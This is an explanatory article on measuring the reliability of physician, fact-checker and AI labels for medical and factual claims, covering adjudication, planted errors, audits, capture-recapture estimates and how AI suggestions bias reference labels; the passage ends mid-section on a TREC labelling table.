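OpenAI tested its grader on 34 criteria that many conversations share. 186 physicians gave 60,896 grades to 29,511 combinations of an answer and a criterion, usually two grades each. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of the combinations. Two people who each randomly marked "met" 77% of the time would disagree on about 35%, which works out to a kappa of roughly 0.37 for the physicians.

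Counting matches would overrate a grader that answers "met" too often, so OpenAI used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". F1 combines precision and recall into one number. A grader that always answered "met" would match 77% of the grades but have a macro-F1 of about 0.435. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 and agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

When two physicians disagree, no grader can match both, so even a perfect grader could match at most about 89% of the grades in this test.

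The comparison with physicians also covered only the criteria shared across conversations, so it doesn't show how well the grader applies criteria specific to one conversation. Those made up 85% of the criteria applied when *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench to grade the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results.

Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in grades, and dropping the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so strict and lenient doctors were not the main cause of disagreement. The criterion being graded accounted for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8% largely as disagreement about particular cases, but it also includes variation that arises because some answers meet a criterion and others don't. Their separate analysis of disagreement alone is better evidence,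 and there the criterion explained 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians split.

### Errors that the first reading missed

HealthBench gave its physicians a criterion to look for, whereas Cecil and Freedman, in *Beyond Majority Vote*, asked people to find the errors themselves. The resulting dataset, MDHJudgments, contains 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and infectious diseases in children. For 140 of them, the prompt had told the model to insert a factual error. The researchers divided the answers into sections at line breaks and kept those that contained a claim.

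The first-pass annotators were eight medical professionals, six students training for medical careers and six AI researchers. Any two of them agreed on about 85% of sections, but nearly always because neither reported an error. Both reported an error in only 2% of cases. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among any number of raters, was 0.15 for sections, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

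GPT-5 then searched the same sections for errors, and the researchers sent 834 of them to adjudication.

| Reason for adjudication | Sections |
|---|---|
| First-pass annotators disagreed | 402 |
| Only GPT-5 reported an error | 389 |
| The annotators and GPT-5 all missed a planted error | 35 |
| First-pass annotators reported an error that GPT-5 missed | 8 |

Two separate groups, medical experts and fact-checkers, adjudicated every section. The medical experts were GPs verified by the recruitment site Prolific, and they were instructed to answer from what they already knew. The fact-checkers had to look for evidence, link to a page and copy out the relevant sentences. Both groups also read the comments of whoever had reported an error, without knowing whether a person or GPT-5 had written them.

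| | Medical experts | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 21 | 156 |
| Pay per hour | $130 | $30 |
| Sections labelled as containing an error | 692 (83%) | 596 (71%) |
| Sections labelled as containing no error | 120 | 172 |
| Sections on which two adjudicators disagreed | 22 | 66 |
| Agreement where two people adjudicated | 81% | 67% |
| Agreement expected by chance (calculated) | 80% | 62% |

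In about 70% of comparisons between a first-pass annotator and a medical expert, the annotator reported no error but the expert found one. The reverse happened in under 3%. For fact-checkers, the figures were 64% and 5%.

The researchers chose these sections for signs of trouble, so the 70% isn't the share of errors that people miss. Recall against the final labels is a more useful measure. An individual first-pass annotator caught 21% of the errors in the medical experts' adjudicated reference and 20% of those in the fact-checkers' version. GPT-5 caught 71% and 80%. Those figures were raised by including its reports in the pool, but new runs that nobody adjudicated still had a median recall of 67% and 74%.

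Before adjudication, only 2% of GPT-5's warnings matched the annotators' labels on the sections where all the first-pass annotators agreed. The annotators had reported just six errors in those sections. When GPT-5 was measured against references that included adjudicated labels, 90% of its warnings were correct.

### How far to trust the adjudicators

The two stages had different instructions, which probably explains part of the gap. Under the first-pass guidelines, annotators didn't have to check references, while the experts' instructions listed an incorrect or non-existent publication as an example of a minor error. Adjudicators attached comments about citations to 21% of the sections that experts labelled as errors.

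The experts' form also pushed them towards finding errors. It included a notice that earlier reviewers had found problems with the excerpt. Experts who saw no error, or felt they needed to research the question, then read the comments and judged the excerpt again, "assuming the comments are correct". Those who had already reported an error weren't asked again, although they could go back and change their answer.

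Experts changed about 20% of their judgments to report an error at that second step. They had already reported an error at the first step in 65% of judgments, and one serious enough to hinder the patient's actions or understanding in 35%. Some of these first-step reports may come from experts who revised their first answer after reading the comments. One reading still seems to miss many errors, but the exact recall figures depend on a procedure that made it easier to add errors than to remove them.

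The experts' 81% agreement was also close to what chance would produce. They labelled so many sections as errors that two experts choosing labels at random, at the same rates, would have agreed about 80% of the time. Their alpha was 0.05. The fact-checkers agreed less often, but their alpha, calculated from the counts, was higher, at about 0.15.

A better design would add sections that nobody had flagged. Adjudicators would then have a reason to answer "no error", and the project could measure their false alarm rate. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that they don't know how well adjudicators would agree on a random sample.

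### Expertise or looking things up?

Medical experts and fact-checkers gave the same label in 73% of comparisons. In 18%, the expert found an error that the fact-checker didn't, and in 9%, the fact-checker found one that the expert didn't.

A fact-checker and a medical expert disagreed about a chatbot's claim that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, can cause long-term fatigue and dizziness in teenagers. A first-pass annotator had objected that it doesn't. The fact-checker searched the websites of major hospitals, found no mention of long-term fatigue and labelled the claim a fabrication. The medical expert said that it was a possible complication for some people. A hospital's page for patients doesn't list every complication, so the fact-checker had little reason to treat the omission as proof that the claim was false.

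Searching was more useful when a chatbot said that people with cystic fibrosis typically need 200% to 300% of the usual calories. GPT-5's comment called this an overstatement, and the fact-checker found a children's hospital leaflet saying that many teenagers with the disease need 30% to 50% more than others. The medical expert replied that many children do need two to three times the usual amount. Project staff can read the leaflet themselves, but they can't check a doctor's memory in the same way.

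This study can't show whether medical knowledge or research matters more, because the experts did no research and Prolific had screened the fact-checkers for research skills rather than medical knowledge. On the first pass, the AI researchers had the highest recall at 37%, followed by the students at 22% and the medical professionals at 12%. The AI researchers and students had to find at least one source per answer and the medical professionals didn't, which hints that research matters more. But each group read a different set of sections, which may explain part of the ranking.

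In 12% of their judgments, the medical experts said they couldn't decide without more research. Their form gave them only the earlier comments to work from, and they labelled nearly all of these sections as errors. The obvious remedy is to let doctors search and require them to quote a source, as the fact-checkers did. If doctors' time is too expensive for that, fact-checkers can collect the evidence and a doctor can judge what it means. Fact-checkers are suited to claims about doses, numbers and official recommendations, but a doctor is needed for claims about urgency or how a general rule applies to one patient.

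### Re-checking an existing benchmark

Cecil and Freedman then applied the same method to MedExpert, a dataset of chatbot answers about pregnancy, maternal health and young adults' mental health. Expert annotators had already marked the errors in these answers. Cecil and Freedman gave medical experts 124 sections where GPT-5's judgments differed from those annotations.

| Section | Experts found an error | Experts found none |
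|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reported an error, MedExpert didn't (65) | 51 (78%) | 14 |
| MedExpert reported an error, GPT-5 didn't (59) | 32 (54%) | 27 |

Some of the newly found errors were trivial. One answer in this dataset claimed that patients usually lie with their feet in stirrups during amniocentesis, which the expert called a minor error. Another described mild bleeding after the procedure as normal, and the expert agreed with GPT-5 that this was a serious error.

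The second row shows that the new experts rejected almost half of the errors that the original annotators had marked and GPT-5 hadn't. Re-checking only the sections where an AI flags an extra error would make any benchmark look as if its only mistakes were missed errors. The researchers also caution that their definition of an error was broader than MedExpert's, which focused on potential harm to patients, so the 78% doesn't measure mistakes by MedExpert's annotators.

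### Discussing labels and calling in a third doctor

A panel can discuss disagreements, pass them to another doctor, or do both. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) did both in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* They asked AI systems questions already answered in Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical evidence that many doctors treat as a gold standard.

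An AI pipeline split the AI systems' conclusions into atomic claims. To measure precision, two medical doctors read the Cochrane review and marked each of the AI's claims as supported, contradicted or not supported. To measure recall, they checked whether the AI's conclusion contained each claim from the review's conclusion. The doctors didn't know whether an AI or a reviewer had written a claim.

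After the first round, the doctors discussed their disagreements and the researchers refined the guidelines. The second round used new claims, so the doctors couldn't raise their agreement by changing old labels.

| Task | Measure | First round | Second round, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Claims | 50 | 79 |
| | Agreement | 64% | 72% |
| | Cohen's kappa | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Recall | Claims | 46 | 73 |
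| | Agreement | 78% | 86% |
| | Cohen's kappa | 0.55 | 0.68 |

Agreement rose by eight points on both tasks. Discussion may well have caused this, but with so few claims, an eight-point rise on either task could be due to chance, and the second set may have been easier.

Across both rounds, the doctors disagreed on about 31% of the precision claims, even though they were reading the same review. Consulting a source narrows the question doctors are answering, but they may still differ on, for example, whether "little effect" in a claim matches "probably no important difference" in the review.

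A third doctor independently settled the 60 or so disagreements. Each claim took a doctor about six minutes, so two doctors needed about 50 hours for all 248. At the $130 an hour that Cecil and Freedman paid, that would cost about $6,500, or $26 per claim, before the third doctor's fee. Choosing up to ten claims from each conclusion saved time because a doctor could check them all against one review.

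The final precision set contained 54 supported claims, 56 unsupported ones and 19 that the review contradicted. Only the contradicted claims are factual errors in the strict sense. Measuring how well a checker finds contradictions would require a much larger set, because each missed contradiction lowers recall by more than five percentage points.

Adjudicating only the disagreements also misses mistakes the doctors share. Cecil and Freedman's pool was better in this respect, since GPT-5 could flag a section that every annotator had approved. But about 1,300 of the sections with claims never reached an adjudicator because nothing had flagged them.

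### Errors in doctors' own notes

Some projects use a doctor's text as the reference and count departures from it as errors, which assumes the doctor's text is correct. Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption in *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*. Five GPs listened to recordings of 57 mock consultations and corrected five notes on each. The GPs didn't know that AI models had written four of the notes and the consulting doctor had written the fifth.

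| Average per note | Doctor's note | AI notes |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect statements | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Omissions | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Time to read and correct | 96.5 seconds | 136.4 seconds |

The doctors' notes were clearly better, but the evaluators still found an average of more than one incorrect statement per note. To see whether these were real mistakes, the researchers asked a senior clinician to re-check two of them. He confirmed two errors in one note. The doctor had described a patient's vomit as "bilious", a word the patient never used, and had recorded that the patient's wife and children were vomiting when only one child had been. The clinician thought the first might be a habit of phrasing and the second an ordinary slip.

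He found nothing wrong with the other note, in which the evaluators had marked conditions that the consulting doctor inferred from the conversation but the patient hadn't named. Two notes are too few to estimate how many of the 1.3 errors were real, but they show that both the doctors who write notes and those who check them can be wrong.

The evaluators also differed from one another. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.54 for the number of incorrect statements and 0.37 for omissions, partly because some doctors record everything and others only the main points. Even when their counts match, two doctors may disagree about which sentences are wrong. When the researchers compared the words that evaluators had marked, the overlap score was 0.43 for incorrect statements and 0.27 for omissions. This is a good reason to have doctors highlight the exact words they object to.

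Other projects can easily copy the practice of mixing doctors' texts with the AI's and leaving them all unlabeled. This gives a project a human error rate for comparison and stops raters from assuming that every text came from a machine.

### One final label, or every doctor's label?

A project needs a single label per claim to report an error rate, but that label can hide why doctors chose it. For the calorie claim, the medical expert and the fact-checker both recorded an error, although the expert rejected part of the objection that had persuaded the fact-checker. Anyone who saw only the two labels would have counted this as complete agreement.

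Consensus is worth seeking when a disagreement comes from a slip or a misread instruction rather than a difference of opinion. One doctor saw no error in a chatbot's statement that ulcerative colitis can cause greasy stools. After reading GPT-5's comment that the disease usually doesn't cause them because it affects the colon, the doctor wrote, "I was initially wrong".

If doctors still disagree after reading the evidence, a majority vote would present a contested claim as settled. Cecil and Freedman left such claims out when they built their reference labels, which avoids that problem but makes the remaining set easier than real answers. In another analysis, they kept the disagreement in the results by giving contested sections fractional values, such as 0.33 when one of three adjudicators saw an error. HealthBench also kept it, by comparing its grader with every physician's grade rather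 than a majority label.

An AI judge's measured agreement with doctors can also depend on which doctors are chosen. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for medical answers in Chinese, a group of mostly resident physicians and a group of mostly senior physicians graded the same answers. The benchmark's AI judge had a macro-F1 of 0.844 against one group and 0.808 against the other.

A single agreement figure is not enough to report a panel's results. In *DischargeBench* (2026), physicians and an AI judge both gave most conversations 4 or 5 out of 5, so their overall agreement was high, yet they could not reliably rank the conversations. In *NPCBench* (2026), a test on cancer of the upper throat, an AI judge agreed with physicians on 70.5% of criteria but marked positive only 51.8% of those physicians had marked positive.

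A project should publish how often both doctors saw an error, how often neither did, and how often they split, rather than only their percentage agreement. It should also keep each doctor's first label, the label after discussion, the adjudicator's decision, and the evidence for each. Readers can then calculate recall, false alarms or kappa themselves and leave out any stage they don't trust.

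## Estimating the errors that checked labels still contain

A label can be wrong even when several doctors agree on it, so anyone who uses checked labels needs to know which kinds of error tend to remain and roughly how many there are.

### Errors that survive checking

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, ran an AI checker on three datasets that people had labelled, then re-examined items where the checker disagreed with the human label. Some labels turned out to be wrong because a mostly true sentence contained a false detail. For example, in ExpertQA, a dataset of AI answers to specialists' questions, an annotator had approved a sentence saying that an in-memory database sits entirely in an application's memory and doesn't store data on disk. The general description is right, but many of these databases also save copies to disk.

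Other errors survive because recognising them takes expertise. SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with abstracts, labels as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 "is not associated with breast cancer". The abstract reported no convincing link for the gene's common variants, which a non-specialist could easily read as confirming the claim. But it also reported a rare mutation that was more common in patients than in the comparison group (0.7% against 0.4%), and geneticists regard CHEK2 as a breast cancer susceptibility gene.

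Some labels were correct when written but are now out of date. SelfAware, a dataset from 2023, still gives China as the world's most populous country, although the answer is now India. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, looked up current answers to the time-sensitive questions in five factuality datasets. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of each dataset's reference answers to those questions no longer matched. The upper figure, for BoolQ, is hard to believe because BoolQ consists of yes/no questions, so nearly two-thirds of its time-sensitive answers would have had to reverse in six years. The look-up software probably caused some of the mismatches, since reviewers found that only 89.5% of a sample of its answers reflected the evidence it had retrieved.

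A checker may also rely on a source that is wrong. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes a French nobleman who became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. A Wikipedia table gave the date as 1492, the year of his birth, and a rater who opened only that table would approve the wrong date.

Semnani and colleagues drew 700 facts at random from English Wikipedia to see how common such conflicts are. An AI tool flagged 44 of the facts as possibly contradicted elsewhere in the encyclopedia, and people confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample. The true share is probably higher, because the tool can miss contradictions. In FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia, other Wikipedia text contradicted 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported.

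Omissions can make a true statement misleading. Factcheck-Bench labels the claim "Lawson was first established in 1975" as true. The Japanese company was established that year, but the Lawson brand goes back to an American dairy store opened in 1939, so the claim needed the words "in Japan". Labels often don't cover larger omissions. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, the first annotators' error labels for sections of medical answers did not cover missing information.

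Errors that the AI helper also missed are the hardest to notice. Huang and colleagues asked PhD students to check sentences in AI-written research reports on their own subjects, and hid 143 claims with known answers among them. The students first worked alone and then reviewed an AI checker's verdicts. When the student had been wrong and the AI was right, students corrected their answers on 32 of 40 claims. When both had been wrong, they corrected none of 16. In the medical study, both the annotators and GPT-5 also missed some of the planted errors.

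### Planting known errors

Hidden claims like these let a project estimate what its checkers miss. Huang and colleagues made most of theirs by altering real sentences from the reports. One edit changed the frequency of antibiotic resistance genes in soil from about one per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. Another swapped the author names on two cited papers. The researchers only had to confirm that an edit had introduced an error, which is much easier than checking a sentence from scratch. The set contained 120 false claims of this kind and 23 true ones.

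On their first attempt, the students labelled 87 of the 143 claims correctly, or 60.8%. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The students caught between 53% and 73% of the 120 false claims. The lower figure assumes they accepted all 23 true claims, and the higher one assumes they rejected them all.

Recall on planted errors gives an estimate of the real errors still missing. If checkers catch a share $r$ of the planted errors and have found $F$ real ones, then

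$$\text{errors missed} \approx F \cdot \frac{1-r}{r}$$

With a recall of 80% and 50 real errors found, about 12 or 13 remain.

After three rounds of reviewing AI verdicts, the students had labelled 130 of the 143 hidden claims correctly. Of those claims, 120 were planted errors and 23 were true, so the students caught at least 89% of the planted errors. The test set also had 501 claims that were not planted errors, including the 23 true hidden ones, and the students marked about 135 of these as unsupported. If all 135 are real errors, and real errors were as easy to catch as planted ones, the students missed at most about 16 more. The second assumption is more reasonable here than it would be for simple word swaps like those in the GenAudit study, because Huang and colleagues modelled their edits on mistakes they had seen in real reports.

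### Auditing a random sample

An expert can also check a random sample of the finished labels. Missed errors are all among the claims that checkers approved, so the sample should come mainly from those. Suppose checkers mark 50 of 1,000 claims as false, and an expert audits 200 of the 950 they approved and finds four false ones. That 2% rate implies about 19 missed errors among the 950, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8% to 5.0%, or about 7 to 48 missed errors.

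*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) found that only 18% of papers on human-annotated datasets reported an error rate. Of the 80 rates it examined, 64 came from a subset of the data, and almost all had very wide confidence intervals. It recommends inspecting at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if that is smaller. Five errors in a sample of 100 give an interval of about 2% to 11%, while 25 errors in 500 give about 3% to 7%. Even if a sample of 100 contains no errors, the true error rate could still be 3%.

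Estimating the rate of rare errors takes much larger samples. *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* by Chung, Krishnan and Kraska (2016) used a list of 858 restaurants in which some appeared twice. Only 106 of the 367,653 possible pairs were duplicates, so a 2% sample, over 7,000 pairs, would contain about two. Estimates from four such samples depended heavily on which pairs were in them. The expert checking the sample also has to catch nearly every error, because missing half of them would halve the estimate.

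Many projects audit only suspicious items, which finds more errors per hour but can't give an overall error rate. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the AI models tested had chosen the same answer and been marked wrong. An AI checker with web search found label errors in 23.8% of the 998 flagged questions it examined. According to the paper, this is not the error rate of the benchmarks as a whole.

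A project can audit both random and disputed items if it keeps the results separate. *The Warrant Gap* (2026), a study of automatic fact-checking, based its overall estimate on 100 random items and reported 150 disputed items on their own. Its auditor was Google's Gemini model rather than an expert, so its sampling plan is a better example than its choice of auditor.

### Two independent checkers

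A second person can label the same items without seeing the first person's labels. The number of real errors that only the second person finds is a minimum for how many the first person missed.

Repeat checks that don't meet this condition can still improve the labels. In the later rounds of the study by Huang and colleagues, the students reconsidered only claims whose current label an AI checker disputed, and they saw its reasoning. They reviewed 621 claims in the first pass, then 361, 247 and 182. The three later rounds took about a third of the total expert time and raised accuracy on the hidden claims from 60.8% to 90.9%. But the students could not catch a false claim in these rounds if both they and the AI had accepted it.

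When the students repeated the task about a month later, with the AI's verdicts still on screen, they made the same decision 92.7% of the time. This consistency doesn't show that their decisions were correct, because they could have repeated their mistakes.

If two checking passes are independent, the overlap between the errors they find gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count wild animals. They mark the animals in one catch and see what share of a second catch is marked.

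Suppose checker A finds 40 errors and checker B finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. B found 20 of A's 40, so B seems to catch half of all errors. If B's 30 errors are half of the total, there are 60. In general, if A finds $n_A$ errors, B finds $n_B$ and they share $m$, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A \, n_B}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60$$

Together they found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different errors, so about 10 of the estimated 60 remain. With counts this small, the standard error of the total is about 5, so the plausible range is 50 to 70 errors, with 0 to 20 still undiscovered.

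The calculation assumes that B's recall is the same on the errors A found and the errors A missed. This assumption fails when some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose the answers contain another 40 errors that neither checker can recognise. A and B would still find 40 and 30 with 20 in common, and the formula would still estimate that 10 remain, when the real number is 50.

Checkers may still find some of the hard errors. In this example, each checker catches 80% of the easy errors and 20% of the hard ones, and their mistakes are otherwise unrelated.

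| Kind of error | Real errors | A finds | B finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 40 | 40 | 32 |
| Hard | 50 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 50 | 34 |

The formula gives 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74 errors in total. The checkers have found 66, so about 8 seem to remain, but 34 actually do. Checkers who use the same sources or read the same AI critique are particularly likely to miss the same errors, as voting raters do. The estimate is therefore best read as a minimum.

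A person and an AI checker might make more independent mistakes than two people would. In Huang and colleagues' first review round, the students were wrong on 56 of the 143 hidden claims and the AI on 39. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would have been wrong on about 15 claims, and both were wrong on 16. This is encouraging, but most of these claims contained planted errors. Real errors that fool both a person and an AI, such as a myth repeated across the web, may be more common than this test suggests.

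False alarms have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. If A and B each also mark ten true statements as errors, with no overlap between the two sets, the formula gives 50 × 40 / 20 = 100 errors, and 30 appear to remain. Someone should therefore confirm every mark before counting. Chung, Krishnan and Kraska found that standard estimators of this type are very sensitive to false alarms. They instead estimate how many more items would change their majority label if more people checked them. This estimate still covers only errors that enough workers would eventually agree on, so it excludes those that no worker can detect.

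### Wrong labels in existing datasets

Researchers increasingly use AI models to look for mistakes in datasets that people have labelled. They run one or more models, select the items where the models' labels differ from the human label, and ask people to decide which label is correct.

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) estimated label errors in four datasets that record whether a text agrees with its source. They combined the answers of four models, each run with four prompts. Two of the researchers then judged items where the combined answer differed from the original label, without seeing either. They agreed on 75.7% of these items at first (kappa 0.49) and discussed the rest.

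In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 items from 14 datasets. An item went to human review only if at least one of four models disputed its label and three AI judges all approved that model's reasoning. Two researchers then read the reasoning and judged whether it was correct. They initially agreed on only 52.4% of items and took a second look at many of the others. Because these two started from the model's argument, they were more open to persuasion than the researchers who judged blind.

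| Study | Dataset | Items | Disputed labels | Labels found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nahum and colleagues | MNBM (summaries) | 160 | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| Nahum and colleagues | BEGIN (dialogue) | 160 | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| Nahum and colleagues | VitaminC (fact-checking) | 160 | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| Nahum and colleagues | PAWS (paraphrases) | 160 | 22.5% | 6.2% |
| Seo and colleagues | 14 datasets combined | 1,749 | 19.7% | 6.7%, and another 9.1% ambiguous |
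| Huang and colleagues | SciFact | 188 | 15.4% | about 9% |
| Huang and colleagues | ExpertQA | 200 | 45% | about 35% |
| Huang and colleagues | Factcheck-Bench | 200 | 18% | up to 16% |

The last three figures are calculated from the counts that Huang and colleagues report, and they are less certain than the others. For ExpertQA, specialists re-labelled 30 disputed claims without seeing the earlier labels and sided with the AI on 28, but they could use AI tools themselves. For Factcheck-Bench, the researchers judged the disputes themselves and attributed 32 of 36 to the dataset. Some of these disputes were about vague claims, such as one calling China's Olympic success "remarkable", which have no clear answer.

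A model's disagreement with a label is a reason to recheck it, but not enough reason to change it. In three of the four datasets that Nahum and colleagues studied, the original label was right more often than the models that disagreed with it. But when the models were more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the labels they disagreed with were wrong.

These error rates are probably minimums, because nobody re-examined the items on which the models agreed with the human label. The method also favours the models used to select items for review. Each correction replaces a human label with the models' answer, so their scores can only rise. After the corrections by Nahum and colleagues, the accuracy of GPT-4, one of the models used in the selection, rose from 73% to 83%. DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model that wasn't used in the selection, fell from second place to eighth out of nine.

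Seo and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding from the ranking the four models that had flagged items. The order still changed once they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous items. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth. A project that compares several AI checkers on uncorrected labels could therefore choose the wrong one.

Some estimates of corrected scores are too high. Huang and colleagues estimate that their checker's accuracy on SciFact rises from 84.6% to 94.7% after disputed items are re-examined. They counted the checker as right on all 12 items where the dataset's evidence didn't support the original label. On the other 17 disputed items, they assumed it was right 40% of the time, because experts had favoured it over the original label in four of the ten cases they could decide.

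Finding wrong labels also requires an accurate checker, because a poor one disputes too many correct labels. SAFE, an automatic checker from 2024, splits an answer into atomic claims, searches Google for each and judges it from the snippets in the results. When Huang and colleagues tested it on 621 sentences from research reports, it was right 55.9% of the time, while accepting every sentence would have been right about 59% of the time. SAFE accepted only 40.6% of the supported sentences. The researchers explain that snippet-based checkers often label a sentence unsupported when their search fails.

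The test was hard for SAFE, which was designed for simpler facts. One unsupported claim was enough to reject a whole sentence, and the evidence was often spread across a technical paper. Experts had also revised the reference labels after reading verdicts from Huang and colleagues' own checker, which may have put competing checkers at a disadvantage. The result is weak evidence of how accurate SAFE is on dates or place names, but it is a good reason to test a checker on the project's own material before using it to find wrong labels.

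### What a dataset's report should disclose

A user can judge the remaining errors only if the people who made the dataset describe how they looked for them. Their report should cover the following:

- **What counts as an error.** The report should list unsupported claims, false citations and omissions separately, or state that the labels exclude them.
- **The date of the labels.** For facts that change, it should also mark the items that need another check.
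- **Recall and false alarms on planted claims.** Accuracy alone can mislead when most of the planted claims are false.
- **The audit.** Readers need the size of the sample, the way the project chose it, the number of errors found and a confidence interval. The results for random and suspicious items should be separate.
- **Who decided.** This includes the auditors' expertise and whether they saw earlier labels or any AI output.
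- **Unresolved items.** The report should give the number of disputed or ambiguous claims and explain whether the dataset keeps them.
- **The version.** Corrections change the scores of every system tested on the data, so published results should name the version they used.

Huang and colleagues give each release of their dataset a version number and publish a list of the labels that changed. They also plan to have experts re-check the dataset whenever updates have altered more than 5% of its labels. The re-checks are meant to keep the labels from gradually drifting towards the judgments of the AI checkers that propose the changes.

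A short disclosure for the audit of 1,000 claims described above could read: "Checkers marked 50 of 1,000 claims false, and a reviewer confirmed all 50. An expert who had seen neither the labels nor any AI output then checked a random sample of 200 of the 950 approved claims and found four errors. About 19 errors probably remain (95% interval: 7 to 48). The checkers caught 32 of 40 planted errors and wrongly rejected three of 60 true claims. The labels reflect the facts on 1 September 2026 and do not cover omissions."

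A reader could then compare the two estimates. A recall of 32 out of 40 implies 12 or 13 missed errors, which is lower than the audit's estimate of 19 but well within its interval. If recall on the planted errors had implied only one or two missed errors, the likely explanation would be that the planted errors were easier to find than the real ones.

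## How AI help biases labels used to test AI judges

Help from an AI judge can bias the labels used to test that judge. If raters accept its mistakes, those mistakes enter the reference labels, and the judge is scored as correct for making them. Researchers call this problem circularity, and it can also arise when the help comes from a similar model. AI help may simply make the count more accurate when the labels are used to count errors in a chatbot's answers. A dataset's report should therefore state whether raters saw an AI checker's output, since this affects which uses the labels are suitable for.

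### What copying does to a judge's score

Suppose a rater and an AI judge each decide whether claims contain an error. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right on 64% of the claims and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%.

Now suppose the rater sees the judge's label and copies it on half of the claims. They agree on all of that half and on 68% of the rest, so overall agreement rises to 84%. Neither has become more accurate, because the copied labels are right 80% of the time and so are the rater's own. If the rater copies a share $c$ of the labels and would otherwise agree with the judge on a share $a$, then

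$$\text{agreement} = c + (1-c)\,a$$

The table also includes two judges that the rater never saw. Judge B is as accurate as judge A, but its mistakes are unrelated to A's. The other judge is never wrong.

| Labels copied from judge A | Accuracy of the labels | Agreement with judge A | Agreement with judge B | Agreement with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 68% | 68% | 80% |
| A quarter | 80% | 76% | 68% | 80% |
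| Half | 80% | 84% | 68% | 80% |
| All | 80% | 100% | 68% | 80% |

When the rater copies half of the labels, judge A scores higher than a perfect judge. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) quotes Ian Soboroff of NIST, the US standards institute, on the extreme case, in which an LLM writes the reference labels. He warned that this means "setting that LLM as a ceiling on performance".

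Copying the judge's labels also hides its mistakes. Judge A is wrong on 20 of every 100 claims. An unaided rater catches 16 of those mistakes, but a rater who copies the judge's labels on half of the claims catches only 8.

Agreement can rise without copying if the AI's help makes the rater more accurate. If the help made the rater right 90% of the time, with mistakes still unrelated to either judge's, agreement with both judge A and judge B would rise from 68% to 74%. Copying raises agreement only with the judge that gave the help. A project can therefore check for copying by scoring a second judge on the same labels. If only the helping judge's score rises, copying is the likely reason.

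### The same texts with and without suggestions

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* measured this effect on subjective labels. Crowdworkers read 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 in New York and chose which of 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, applied to each. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked unaided, while other groups saw themes suggested by GPT-4. The researchers then scored GPT-4 against each group's labels.

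| Measure | Unaided labels | Labels made with GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's average F1 score | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Overlap with GPT-4's themes, majority of five people | 40% | 81–87% |
| Overlap with GPT-4's themes, all five people | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover three ways of displaying the suggestions, and the F1 score in the right-hand column comes from the group that saw them as plain text. Overlap was above 80% even when the display told people that the suggestions came from an AI. The open model Llama 3.1 gained slightly more when people saw its suggestions, with its score rising from 0.44 to 0.79.

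Labels for individual themes changed even more. Unaided annotators labeled four excerpts as showing that people had based their vaccine decisions on data, while annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text labeled 19 that way. Annotators failed 11.6% of the attention checks overall, with no significant difference between the groups, so the checks did not reveal these changes.

These labels require interpretation, and unaided annotators often disagreed, so many people probably had no firm opinion. Raters checking a date can look it up, so I expect them to copy the AI less. The experiment is still unusually clear evidence because every group labelled the same excerpts.

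High agreement among the raters wouldn't have exposed the copying, just as it can't expose errors they all miss. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) lists circular validation among the risks of using LLMs as annotators and judges.

### Editing GPT-4o's labels at TREC

The largest comparison on a task close to fact-checking comes from TREC, NIST's evaluation programme. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) examined answers to questions from Bing's search logs. The answers came from 45 submissions by systems that search a document collection and cite what they find.

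Assessors trained by NIST read each sentence of an answer with the first passage it cited and chose "full support", "partial support" or "no support". GPT-4o did the same without giving reasons. On 22 topics, the assessors chose labels without seeing GPT-4o's. On another 14, they saw GPT-4o's label and could keep or change it.

| | Labelled from scratch | Edited from GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|
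| Topics | 22 | 14 |
| Labels | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Exact agreement with GPT-4o | 56% | 72.1% |
| Cohen's kappa (calculated) | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Assessors chose "no support" | 34.7% | 30.7% |
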